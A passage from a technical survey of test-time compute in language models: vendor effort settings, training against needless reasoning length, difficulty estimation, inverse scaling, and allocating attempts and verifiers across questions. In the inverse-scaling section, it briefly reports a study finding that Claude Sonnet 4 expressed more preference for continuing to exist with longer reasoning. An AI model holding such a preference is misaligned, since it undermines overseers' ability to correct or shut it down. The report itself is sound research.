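so missing the target by 1,000 tokens cost 0.3. Commercial effort settings use words such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers, and their developers have not published how they train for them.

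Routers choose between models before either has started. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained a router to estimate from the question alone how likely a strong model is to give a better answer than a weak one, and to send the question to the strong model if the estimate passes a threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a router in ChatGPT that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. A router can reduce the compute per token as well as the number of tokens, because the weaker model can be smaller. But it has to estimate the difficulty before any model has worked on the question, and switching models mid-conversation wastes the KV cache, since one model can't use another's.

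A model that decides how long to reason continues until it writes a marker that ends its reasoning. It can respond to what it finds along the way, for instance by continuing when a check fails. How well it chooses when to stop depends entirely on training, and the user can't predict what a response will cost. Deployed systems therefore combine the model's own decision with an effort setting and a hard limit.

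### Adaptive thinking in Claude

Anthropic used to let developers set a token budget for Claude's reasoning, but the October 2026 version of its developer guide, *Steering thinking*, describes that parameter as a legacy feature of older models. Current Claude models judge how much reasoning each request needs and may skip it altogether. They can also reason between tool calls, though when a model makes a series of them, the first request usually gets most of the reasoning.

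Developers can influence how long Claude reasons by choosing among five effort levels, from "low" to "max", though not every model has all five. The default is "high" on most models and "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. At "low", Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks. At "max", it reasons most readily and without a limit on length. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* still described Claude as always reasoning at the top two levels, but by the end of October no level guaranteed that it would.

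The effort setting is only guidance, so a separate hard limit caps the cost of each request. The limit covers reasoning and answer together, so one that suits a short reply may leave no room for the answer once Claude starts to reason. When that happens, Anthropic advises developers to raise the limit if the question needed the reasoning and to lower the effort if it didn't. Because the limit applies to each request separately, it doesn't cap the total cost of a task in which Claude calls tools many times.

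Instructions in the prompt also work, but less reliably. Asking the model to answer directly usually discourages reasoning, though not on Haiku 5.5. Small changes in wording can also matter. Anthropic recommends trying a lower effort level first and using a sample of real requests to measure how often the model reasons, how many tokens it uses, its latency and the quality of its answers.

Changing the effort level mid-conversation invalidates the stored KV cache, because the software writes the level into the prompt. In Anthropic's example, the model reused 3,546 cached tokens for a second question about a text, but had to process all of them again for a third question at a different effort level. A newer option, still in beta, changes the effort for a single message and keeps the cache.

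### OpenAI and Google in late 2026

OpenAI's models work in much the same way, with the developer choosing an effort setting and the model adjusting its reasoning within it. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models lists seven effort values: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Each model accepts only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't accept "none", so a developer can't switch their reasoning off. Within a setting, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

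A separate "pro" mode does more work for each answer and costs more. Users can combine it with any effort level the model accepts. OpenAI recommends the "xhigh" effort level only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit.

As with Claude, if the model reaches a hard limit while still reasoning, the developer pays for the reasoning tokens but may get no visible answer. OpenAI advises reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer when first trying these models.

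Google has also moved from token budgets to levels. In Gemini 2.5, developers could set a soft limit on reasoning tokens of up to 24,576 or 32,768, depending on the model (Google Cloud, *Thinking*). If they set no limit, the model decided how long to reason, up to 8,192 tokens. Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025), in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, announced that a thinking level would replace the token limit from Gemini 3 onwards. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes the levels as relative allowances that don't guarantee a number of tokens.

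The September 2026 version of Google's *Gemini thinking* lists low, medium and high reasoning levels for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with medium as the default. At every level, the model adjusts its reasoning to the complexity of the request. It doesn't adjust its reasoning to fit the separate hard limit on output, so a small limit truncates answers without making the reasoning more concise. The Gemini 4 models kept the levels. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) reports four for Neon, and *Build with Gemini 4 Argon* (Carnes, 2026) describes them as configurable on Argon.

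### Training against needless length

Subtracting a penalty for every token from the reward is a simple way to shorten reasoning, but it can train a model to guess at hard problems instead of reasoning through them. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, the penalty is 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, and the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem if it reasons for 10,000 tokens. Its expected reward for reasoning is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. The expected reward for guessing immediately is about zero, so the training favours guessing.

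In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a hard token limit instead of a penalty per token. A response was rewarded only if the right answer appeared before the limit. A sudden tight limit would have cut off most responses, so they lowered it in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. On AIME 2024, the method halved the reasoning length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reduced its accuracy by two points.

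*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to choose between reasoning and answering directly. For each response, the objective adds up

(δ if the model skipped reasoning, otherwise 0) + reward − the original model's average reward on this question

where δ is a small bonus, 0.05 in their main runs. The last term is the same for all responses to a question, so skipping pays whenever it costs less than five points of accuracy. Suppose the model answers the bakery's question correctly 96% of the time without reasoning and 99% of the time with it. Skipping is worth 0.96 + 0.05 = 1.01, which beats 0.99. On a harder question with success rates of 60% and 90%, reasoning wins.

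The original model never skipped its reasoning, so it would have had no direct answers to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore made half of the training responses start without reasoning. Across three sets of mathematics problems, average response length fell by 53% and accuracy rose by 2.4 points. The model was again small, with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Reading the difficulty from the KV cache

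*Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small separate network to choose between reasoning and answering directly, without retraining the model. After prefill, the KV cache already holds a representation of the question. The method combines the stored keys and values into a single vector, and a two-layer network turns this into a difficulty score between 0 and 100.

To produce training data for the network, the model answered questions from GSM8K and MATH (a set of harder competition problems) both with and without reasoning. Each question got a difficulty score of 0 if the direct answer was right and shorter than 128 tokens, 25 if it was right but longer, 75 if only the reasoned answer was right, and 100 if both were wrong.

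Xing and colleagues tested two ways to use the score. In the first, the software checks the score once, before the model starts to write, and inserts the marker that opens the reasoning if the score exceeds a threshold. In the second, the software also recalculates the score at checkpoints during the answer. It closes the reasoning if the score drops below one threshold and opens it if the score rises above another.

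The table shows their results on 500 problems from MATH, for the best settings they found. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the accuracy expected if the model reasoned on a randomly chosen share of the questions and used the same average number of tokens.

| Model and rule | Correct | Average tokens | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, never reasons | 56.8% | 616 | – |
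| Qwen3-8B, always reasons | 61.0% | 4,150 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, decides once | 60.4% | 3,963 | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, decides repeatedly | 57.8% | 727 | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B, never reasons | 53.6% | 540 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B, always reasons | 59.0% | 1,839 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B, decides once | 57.8% | 1,506 | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B, decides repeatedly | 56.6% | 657 | 54.1% |

Xing and colleagues highlight the reduction from 4,150 tokens to 727, with a loss of only 3.2 points. But never reasoning would have lost just one more point and saved another 111 tokens. On Qwen3-8B, the repeated decision beat random choice by four or five questions out of 500, and the single decision did slightly worse than random. The result for DeepSeek-R1-14B is more convincing, at about 12 questions better than random. The Qwen team's technical report lists a score above 95% for Qwen3-8B on these problems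 with reasoning, so the test conditions may also have understated the benefit of reasoning.

Choosing a mode this way takes almost no extra computation, which is a clear advantage over a router. The model has to process the prompt anyway, and it keeps the same cache whichever mode the software selects.

### Too much reasoning, and too little

Reasoning models can write far more than a question needs. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, to add 2 and 3. It wrote 13 solutions in succession, using 901 tokens. On mathematics benchmarks, the first solution in a response was usually right already, and the later ones mostly repeated or confirmed it. The waste can be large even on problems that need some work. On GSM8K, Xing and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 94% to 95% and took nearly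 four times as many tokens.

Stopping too soon is harder to detect, because a short wrong answer looks like any other short answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, found a version of this problem inside long responses, where the models they studied often dropped a promising approach after a few sentences and started another. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one correct line of thought that the model had abandoned. They improved accuracy without retraining by making the models less likely to produce words that announce a new approach.

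In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, up to a point, and then reasoned less even though they had tokens left. Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the full list of moves for others exceeded the output limit. Stopping early is sensible in such cases, so the results don't show how often models stop early on hard problems they could have solved.

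A developer can look for both failures by running the same questions at two effort levels and comparing accuracy and reasoning tokens. If the model uses many more tokens at the higher level but gets the same questions right, it was reasoning too much at that level. If it solves questions at the higher level that it got wrong after little reasoning at the lower one, it was stopping too soon at the lower level.

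### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning can also make answers worse. The negative correlation between length and accuracy mentioned earlier doesn't establish this, because hard questions draw long responses. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) dealt with the problem in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* in two ways. They set different reasoning budgets for the same questions, and they let models choose their own length and compared shorter and longer responses to the same question. They built four types of task:

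- Counting with distractors. The model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, along with an irrelevant probability or piece of code, and has to say how many fruits there are. As reasoning grew longer, Claude models increasingly tried to use the irrelevant details. OpenAI's models resisted these but were misled when a question resembled a famous puzzle.
- Prediction with misleading features. The model estimates students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, models moved from the sensible assumption that study time matters most to weaker predictors such as sleep. Giving them a few examples with the correct grades largely solved this.
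- Logic puzzles with many constraints. All the models had trouble keeping track of the clues over long reasoning, and some went on testing hypotheses without settling on an answer.
- Questions about AI risk. With longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more of a preference for continuing to exist.

Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out such failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can do harm but not how often it does.

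Later work has found related problems in less artificial settings. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested models on factual questions. Longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy and often led to more invented answers, as models gathered arguments for a first guess. When invented answers became rarer, it was often because the model declined to answer. This fits the evidence from looped models, which also gained little on recall from extra computation.

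In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly and separated consistent mistakes from ones that varied between attempts. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of errors that varied. Errors of this type are easier to reduce by repeated attempts. All these studies predate the models on sale in late 2026, and the balance may have shifted since.

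### Long documents: updating weights instead of writing more

Reasoning tokens also help less when the relevant fact is in a very long text. In *Let's (Not) Just Put Things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid a one-line bug in a large code repository and varied how much of the surrounding code the model saw, up to 10,000 lines. They did the same with a single error in a log of bank transactions. In both tests, accuracy fell as the text grew. Reasoning helped with short texts, but its benefit almost disappeared with long ones.

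They attribute this to score dilution. Attention weights add up to 1, so irrelevant tokens whose keys match the query fairly well take weight away from the relevant one. If m irrelevant tokens have match scores within Δ of the relevant token's, its weight can be at most

1 / (1 + m × e^(−Δ))

With Δ = 5, the relevant token gets at most 60% of the attention when there are 100 such tokens, and at most 1.5% when there are 10,000. For its share to stay constant, its lead over the others has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. A reasoning token uses the same weights to search the same text, so it has the same difficulty finding the passage. It helps later tokens only if it picks up some of the missing information itself.

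Their alternative, query-only test-time training, spends the computation on changing the model slightly for the text at hand:

1. Process the text once and store its keys and values.
2. Pick a random stretch of 128 tokens from it and calculate how well the model predicts them, using the stored cache.
3. Adjust only the matrices that produce the queries, so that the prediction improves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 32 times in all, and then answer the question with the adjusted model.

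This method is practical because it changes only the query matrices. If the keys and values changed too, the software would have to process the whole text again at every step, and a single step on 100,000 tokens would take as much computation as writing about 120,000. When only the query matrices change, a run of N steps on k tokens takes about as much computation as writing 2 × N × k reasoning tokens. The standard run of 32 steps on 128 tokens is therefore equivalent to 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 reasoning tokens, and Bansal and colleagues gave the reasoning model exactly that many.

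The comparison used Qwen3 models on two collections of long-document tasks. On average, reasoning tokens raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score by 3 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 10, while the weight updates raised the scores by 11 and 17 points. On questions about code repositories, the larger model scored 30% with neither method, 44% with reasoning and 52% with the updates. For summaries, where the model has to condense the text more than search it, the updates did about as well as reasoning. In some tests with very long texts, reasoning did worse than answering directly.

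The theoretical case for the method is weaker than these results. Bansal and colleagues prove that a training step moves the query towards the relevant key, but they assume a loss that rewards attention to that key. In the actual training, the model learns to predict random stretches of the text, and nothing in the loss indicates which passage the question needs. They did measure more attention on the relevant tokens after training, so this general training still seems to help the model attend to what the question needs.

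The comparison also counts only FLOPs, which leaves out the extra memory reads on a busy service. After the updates, each request has its own query matrices, so the chip can no longer read one set of those weights for a whole batch. The method requires access to the weights, so customers of closed models can't use it unless the provider offers it.

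## Dividing a fixed budget of attempts among questions

Anyone who runs a model on many questions with a fixed total number of attempts can also vary how many each question gets. A natural rule is to give harder questions more attempts. This works well when the budget is large enough for the model to solve most of the questions, but when the model fails most of them, the rule wastes attempts on questions the model has almost no chance of solving.

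### Matching the method to the difficulty

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, showed that the best use of test-time compute depends on how hard a question is for the model. They had a version of Google's PaLM 2 answer each of 500 MATH problems 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five groups by pass rate. They chose the method that worked best for each group and budget.

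Some of the methods relied on a verifier trained to score each step of a solution. Best-of-N generates N complete solutions and picks the one with the best score. Beam search scores partial solutions after each step and continues only the highest-scoring ones. Beam search did better than best-of-N on fairly hard problems, but on easy ones its accuracy fell as the budget grew, apparently because it found solutions that the verifier mistakenly scored highly. Snell and colleagues also compared independent attempts with a series of revisions, in which the model tries to improve its previous answers. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, and a mixture of the two worked best on harder ones.

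Choosing the method by difficulty gave about the same accuracy as best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 attempts instead of 256. These savings don't count the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty. On the hardest fifth of the problems, no search method made much progress. Every problem had the same budget, so the experiments did not test whether moving attempts from one problem to another would help.

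### Putting a price on each attempt

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, treat that question as a constrained optimization problem. The aim is to maximize average accuracy while using at most B attempts per question on average. All the questions draw on the same budget, so their allocations depend on one another. A price λ for each attempt removes this dependence, because each question can then get the number of attempts b that maximizes

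accuracy with b attempts − λ × b

The method, published in April 2026, has four steps:

1. Collect 48 answers to each training question, and estimate how often a majority vote would be right with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts.
2. Choose a price and find the best number of attempts for each question.
3. If the average exceeds B, raise the price, and if it is below B, lower it. Repeat until the average is close to B. This works because a higher price never increases the average.
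4. Train a small classifier to predict the best number of attempts for a new question from cheap features, such as its length and how many numbers it contains.

For DeepSeek-V3 on MATH, the penalty per attempt was 0.021 when the budget allowed an average of two attempts per question and 0.057 when it allowed an average of 1.5. Suppose a question's accuracy rises from 35% with one attempt to 90% with 16. At the lower penalty, 16 attempts score 0.90 − 0.34 = 0.56 and a single attempt scores 0.33, so the extra attempts are worthwhile. At the higher penalty, 16 attempts score 0.90 − 0.91 = −0.01, so the question gets fewer attempts.

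Even with an average budget of three attempts per question, 63% to 69% of the MATH questions got only one. The model answered many of these correctly with one attempt and still failed others with 16. The extra attempts went mainly to questions of medium difficulty. Increasing the attempts from one to 16 raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 5.2 points on the easiest of three difficulty levels, 7.2 on the middle one and 2.9 on the hardest.

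With the classifier and a budget of three, DeepSeek-V3 scored 57.5%, against 53.4% when a similar number of attempts was assigned to questions at random. Zhai and colleagues highlight a larger gain of 5.8 points over a fixed allocation, but that allocation used only two attempts per question, and a majority vote needs at least three to correct a mistake. The classifier may also do worse on new questions, because the reported scores probably include the 160 of the 200 questions it was trained on. Accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between random splits, and scores on the 40 held-out questions alone would vary far more.

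### The value of one more attempt

Zhai and colleagues had to measure accuracy separately for each number of attempts because they used majority voting. If a question counts as solved when at least one attempt is right, a formula is enough. Let p be the pass rate and suppose the attempts are independent. The first k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Another attempt helps only if they have all failed and it succeeds, so its value is

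p × (1 − p)^k

For k of at least one, this value is low at both extremes. If p is close to 0, the new attempt will probably fail, and if p is close to 1, an earlier attempt has probably succeeded. To find the peak, take the derivative with respect to p:

(1 − p)^(k−1) × (1 − (k + 1) × p)

This is zero at p = 1/(k + 1). A second attempt therefore helps most on a question with a 50% pass rate, a sixth attempt on one with 17%, and a sixteenth attempt on one with 6%.

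Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, and Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, both use this formula to assign attempts one at a time, each to the question where it adds the most. This gives the best possible split because each further attempt at a question adds less than the one before.

Consider three questions with pass rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01, and a budget of six attempts.

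| Pass rate | 1st attempt | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.072 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Two of the six largest values are in the first row and four are in the second, so the best split is 2, 4 and 0 attempts, with an average of 1.75 questions solved. With an even split, the average is 1.52. If harder questions get more attempts, in a split of 1, 2 and 3, the average is 1.44.

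With a larger budget of 23 attempts, harder questions do get more, and the best split is 2, 10 and 11. The hardest question gets none of the first 12 attempts and all of the next 11.

Bae also gives a formula for the best number of attempts, ignoring the need for whole numbers. With r = −ln(1 − p), it is

k = ln(r/λ) / r if r is greater than λ, and otherwise 0

where λ again depends on the budget. In the example with six attempts, λ is about 0.07. At that value, a question with a pass rate below 7% gets nothing, and a question with a pass rate of 18% would get the most attempts. As the budget grows, λ falls and both figures move towards harder questions.

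Bae traces the principle to search theory from the 1950s and to crowdsourcing, where one method saves money by setting very ambiguous items aside. Some developers apply it in reinforcement learning by dropping training questions that the model always or never solves. When all the responses in a group get the same reward, subtracting the group's average leaves zero for each response, so the model has nothing to learn from.

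### How much the difficulty rule gains

Bae surveyed 221 papers on varying test-time compute between inputs. Most vary something other than the number of attempts, such as reasoning length. At least 13 give the hardest questions the most independent attempts and have no rule for giving up on hopeless ones. The count is approximate because software selected the papers and a language model helped classify them.

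Bae measured the effect of such rules by replaying stored answers, many of them from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling with 10,000 answers per problem. The budget was fixed in advance at an average of 16 attempts per problem. In the table, the attainable gain is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of problems solved with the best allocation and the share solved with an even split. The last two columns give the share of that gain achieved by two published rules. The calibration rule gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. The tier rule sorts problems into three groups and gives the harder groups more attempts, in the ratio 21:30:45. Both rules used the true pass rates.

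| Problems and model | Mean pass rate | Attainable gain | Calibration rule | Tier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% | −34% |
| Programming contests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 | 2% | −16% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% | −34% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% | 15% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% | 32% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% | 28% |

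Across all the workloads, the calibration rule captured 50% to 100% of the attainable gain where the model did fairly well, and at most 13% where it mostly failed. It gained little on hard workloads because few problems there have a pass rate of at least 17%, which is needed for a 95% chance of success within 16 attempts. The rule therefore gives nearly every problem the maximum number of attempts, which amounts to an even split. The tier rule did worse than an even split because it moved attempts to hopeless problems.

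Whether a workload is hard in this sense depends on the budget as well as the model. Bae multiplied the average number of attempts by the mean pass rate. The calibration rule captured at least half of the gain when this product was 4 or more, and at most 13% when it was 1.5 or less. No workload had a product between 1.5 and 4. In five of the eight surveyed papers with usable figures, the easier tests had products of about 4 to 17, so the papers' rules were probably close to the best possible on those tests.

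A mean pass rate doesn't show how many problems a model almost never solves. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B solves 27% of MATH problems per attempt on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them, but they actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Estimating the pass rates

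In practice, nobody knows the pass rates in advance. Bae estimated them from a similar model's results on the same problems and assigned attempts by their marginal value. This gained 3.3 to 6.6 points over an even split for the Pythia models on MATH and 2.6 points for Llama-3-8B on programming contests, but almost nothing for Llama-3-70B. Using MATH's official difficulty levels instead gained only about 0.7 points, whichever allocation rule was used.

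Nguyen's method needs no earlier results. The model answers each question twice. If the two answers agree, the question gets no more attempts, and the questions whose two answers differ share the rest of the budget. A majority vote then determines the final answer to each question. With an average of four attempts per question, accuracy was 2.3 points higher than with an even split, averaged over five models and five benchmarks. The advantage had largely disappeared at 16 attempts.

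Two answers aren't enough to distinguish a question of medium difficulty from a hopeless one, since they may differ in both cases. Although Nguyen derived the method from the marginal-value formula, it gave the hardest questions the most attempts. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, the average rose from 2.95 attempts at the easiest level to 4.76 at the hardest. Accuracy improved most at the second-easiest level, from 65.9% to 69.3%.

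Models don't seem to divide a budget well on their own. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees a whole exam, with the points for each question, and has one budget of reasoning tokens for all of it. According to Bae's summary, models mostly solved the questions in order instead of rationing their tokens.

### Taking turns when a verifier is available

With a verifier, the system can make attempts one at a time and drop a question as soon as an answer passes. This alone saves many attempts. The system must still decide which unsolved question to try next. The simplest policy is round-robin, which tries every unsolved question once before starting another round.

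Without information that distinguishes the questions, the best policy is round-robin, which gives each unsolved question one attempt in turn. Suppose each question is equally likely to have a pass rate of 0.9, 0.3 or 0.01. The chance that a first attempt succeeds is 0.40. A failure makes the lower pass rates more likely, so the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls to 0.17 after one failure and 0.11 after two. The best question to try next is therefore always an unsolved one with the fewest failures. This result assumes that attempts are independent and use equal compute, and that the verifier is always right and uses no compute.

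This complicates the survey's count of 13 papers. One of them, *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), drops solved questions and keeps sampling the rest. Bae counts this as giving harder questions more attempts, but with a perfect verifier it is the same as round-robin. The method also adds answers to similar questions to the prompt, so its attempts are not independent and pass rates can rise as sampling continues. Prompts of this kind raised the share of questions solved within eight attempts from 85.9% to 87.9% in a test on 198 difficult science questions.

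Earlier results can improve on round-robin. Bae's main policy for using them is Thompson Sampling, a method from the 1930s for choosing between uncertain options:

1. Sort the questions into five groups by a related model's pass rate on them.
2. Start each question with a range of likely pass rates, taken from the current model's results on other questions in the same group.
3. For every unsolved question, draw one pass rate at random from its range, and attempt the question with the highest draw.
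4. If the answer passes, remove the question. If it fails, make low pass rates more likely for that question, and return to step 3.

The random draws favour promising questions but still sometimes pick the others. With an average of 16 attempts per MATH problem, Pythia-1.4B solved 14% of the problems under round-robin and 27% under Thompson Sampling that used results from Pythia-6.9B. Without those results, Thompson Sampling did no better than round-robin. Two other standard policies gained about as much with the same information and nothing without it, so the information matters far more than the choice of policy.

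The gains were smaller on programming contests and formal proofs, at about four points and two points respectively. Most of the models tested are small and old. With newly generated answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gain was 1.8 to 2.4 points at four attempts per problem and roughly zero at 16. Bae did not test frontier reasoning models.

### How good the information must be

Bae measured the quality of the information by its rank correlation with the true pass rates, which is 1 if it orders the questions perfectly and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. Adding noise to the results from Pythia-6.9B steadily reduced the gain for Pythia-1.4B, from 12 points at a correlation of 0.93 to 4 points at 0.67 and almost nothing at 0.42. The break-even point for Thompson Sampling was between 0.3 and 0.4, but it will differ on other workloads.

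Correlations from past runs of related models on the same questions are well above that level, at 0.69 to 0.93. Iyengar independently found a correlation of 0.80 between Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on MATH. Statistical predictions from the wording of a problem take less compute, but their correlations were at most 0.23. This casts further doubt on predicting the right number of attempts from simple text features, as Zhai and colleagues do. When Gemini and Claude judged which problems would be hard, their correlations were near 0.8 for Llama-3-70B but only 0.36 to 0.40 for the Pythia models. Running a smaller model on each problem first used more compute than it saved.

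The method therefore suits work that repeats the same questions, such as benchmarks, regression tests and reinforcement learning. A user's new question has no history, so round-robin is the sensible default.

Using past results can also reduce the number of problems solved on an easy workload. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, round-robin solved 91% of a set of harder MATH problems. Thompson Sampling with results from the 7-billion-parameter version solved about four percentage points fewer, because it withheld attempts from the few hard problems that remained. Bae's remedy, tempering, mixes each question's range of pass rates with the range for all questions. Choosing the mixture by cross-validation eliminated the loss, but also part of the gain on hard workloads.

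### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

A false acceptance removes a question from the pool with a wrong answer. This is especially likely for hopeless questions, because every attempt at them is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. In Bae's tests with Pythia-1.4B, the gain from past results was 11.1 points with a perfect verifier, 6.7 points when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and 0.6 points when it accepted 5%. At 5%, round-robin ended with false acceptances on 79% of the problems. Rejecting 20% of right answers did not reduce the gain, since the system could try again.

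Iyengar gives a formula for the chance of ending with a right answer after N attempts, if the system picks at random among the accepted ones. Let t be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones. One attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability a = t × p, and any accepted answer with probability s = a + f × (1 − p). The chance of success is then

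(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

More attempts bring the second factor close to 1 but can't raise the result above a/s. With t = 1 and f = 0.05, that limit is 90% for the question with a pass rate of 0.3 and 17% for the one with a pass rate of 0.01.

Checking the same answer again may not help much, because verifiers share mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Bae found that nine trained verifiers performed close to chance on hard science questions. Proof checkers and good unit tests are much more reliable, but *Large Language Monkeys* describes software tests that accepted incorrect programs or rejected correct ones.

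A wrong answer may also be worse than none. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry programming problems until a program passed the usual tests, then applied more thorough ones. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the usual tests but failed the thorough ones. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to these programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation.

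### Partial credit and longer attempts

The preference for medium difficulty holds when an answer is either right or wrong. For graded quality, Bae assumes that the expected loss after k attempts is a + b × k^(−α), where b is the part that more attempts can reduce. The best number of attempts is then proportional to b^(1/(1+α)), so questions with more room for improvement should get more attempts. With α = 1, a question with four times as much reducible loss should get twice as many.

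The marginal-value formula also doesn't determine how long an attempt should be, because p is the pass rate at whatever length the system uses, from a short answer to a long reasoning trace. Two attempts with a pass rate of 0.3 each have a 51% chance of at least one success, so a single attempt twice as long is better only if its pass rate exceeds 0.51. A question that many short attempts fail to solve may be solvable with a longer one.

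## Adding computation to the stored cache before decoding

A system can add computation to the KV cache after the model has read the question and before it starts to answer, instead of having the model write out more reasoning. In the best-known version, a second model reads the cache and adds a few dozen vectors to it in one parallel pass. These vectors improved a small model's answers, but later experiments raised doubts about how much the second model itself contributes.

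### A coprocessor that reads the cache

Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation*, developed the method at Google DeepMind and published the final version at the ICML conference in 2025. It has five steps:

1. A frozen model, whose weights never change, reads the prompt and fills its KV cache.
2. A coprocessor receives this cache and a fixed series of soft tokens. The coprocessor has the same architecture as the frozen model but its own weights. The soft tokens are vectors that training adjusts and that stand for no word.
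3. In a single pass, the coprocessor turns each soft token into a latent embedding, a vector that the frozen model can read as if it were a token.
4. The frozen model processes the latent embeddings, which adds their keys and values to its cache.
5. It writes the answer as usual, attending to both the prompt and the added entries.

The main advantage is speed. Suppose the frozen model and the coprocessor each have 2 billion parameters and the system adds 64 embeddings. By the 2N rule, each model needs 256 billion FLOPs to process them, so together they use as much computation as the frozen model would use to generate 128 ordinary tokens. Generating those tokens would take about 166 milliseconds at the earlier figure of 1.3 milliseconds each, while the two passes take about 2.6 milliseconds because each model reads its weights only once. The system also needs memory for a second set of weights.

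The method adds much less depth than written reasoning does. An embedding goes through the coprocessor's layers and then the frozen model's, so if each model has 40 layers, the longest sequence is about 80 layers, however many embeddings there are. With 64 written reasoning tokens, the longest sequence could be up to 2,600 layers.

### Training at 128 points in each text

The coprocessor learns from ordinary text, without questions or worked solutions. Its objective is to make the text that follows an insertion point as likely as possible. For an insertion after token t, training maximizes

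log p(next 16 tokens | tokens 1 to t, latent embeddings)

Predicting 16 tokens instead of one encourages the coprocessor to produce information that stays useful for a while. Each training step works as follows:

1. The frozen model processes a text of 2,048 tokens.
2. The software picks 128 positions in it at random.
3. At each position, the coprocessor reads the cache up to that point and returns a group of latent embeddings.
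4. The frozen model reads each group and predicts the 16 tokens after it, seeing the true earlier tokens each time.
5. The software passes the gradients back through the frozen model and adjusts only the coprocessor and the soft tokens.

An attention mask prevents each group of embeddings from attending to later text or to the other groups, so the software can handle all the positions together. With 128 positions, one text provides 2,048 predictions, as many as in ordinary training. However, with 64 embeddings per position, the frozen model must process 12,288 vectors instead of 2,048.

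The latent embeddings are continuous, so gradients can flow through them and training needs no reinforcement learning. Written reasoning blocks gradients because the model has to choose discrete words.

Liu and colleagues compared several variants by their accuracy on GSM8K. Predicting 16 tokens ahead worked slightly better than predicting 4, 8 or 32. A coprocessor that started from the frozen model's weights reached 26.76% with 32 embeddings, compared with 25.78% for one that started from random weights. Giving the coprocessor only the last layer's vectors, instead of the whole cache, lowered accuracy to 23.20%.

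### Results with Gemma-2 2B

The frozen model was Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. When the coprocessor inserted 64 embeddings, perplexity on the next token fell by 3.94%. The benefit was smaller for later tokens but lasted beyond the 16 tokens used in training, and perplexity was still 1.20% lower on the 32nd token. The next table gives scores in percent on some of the 17 benchmarks. None of these results involved task-specific training.

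| Benchmark | Gemma alone | 16 embeddings | 32 embeddings | 64 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
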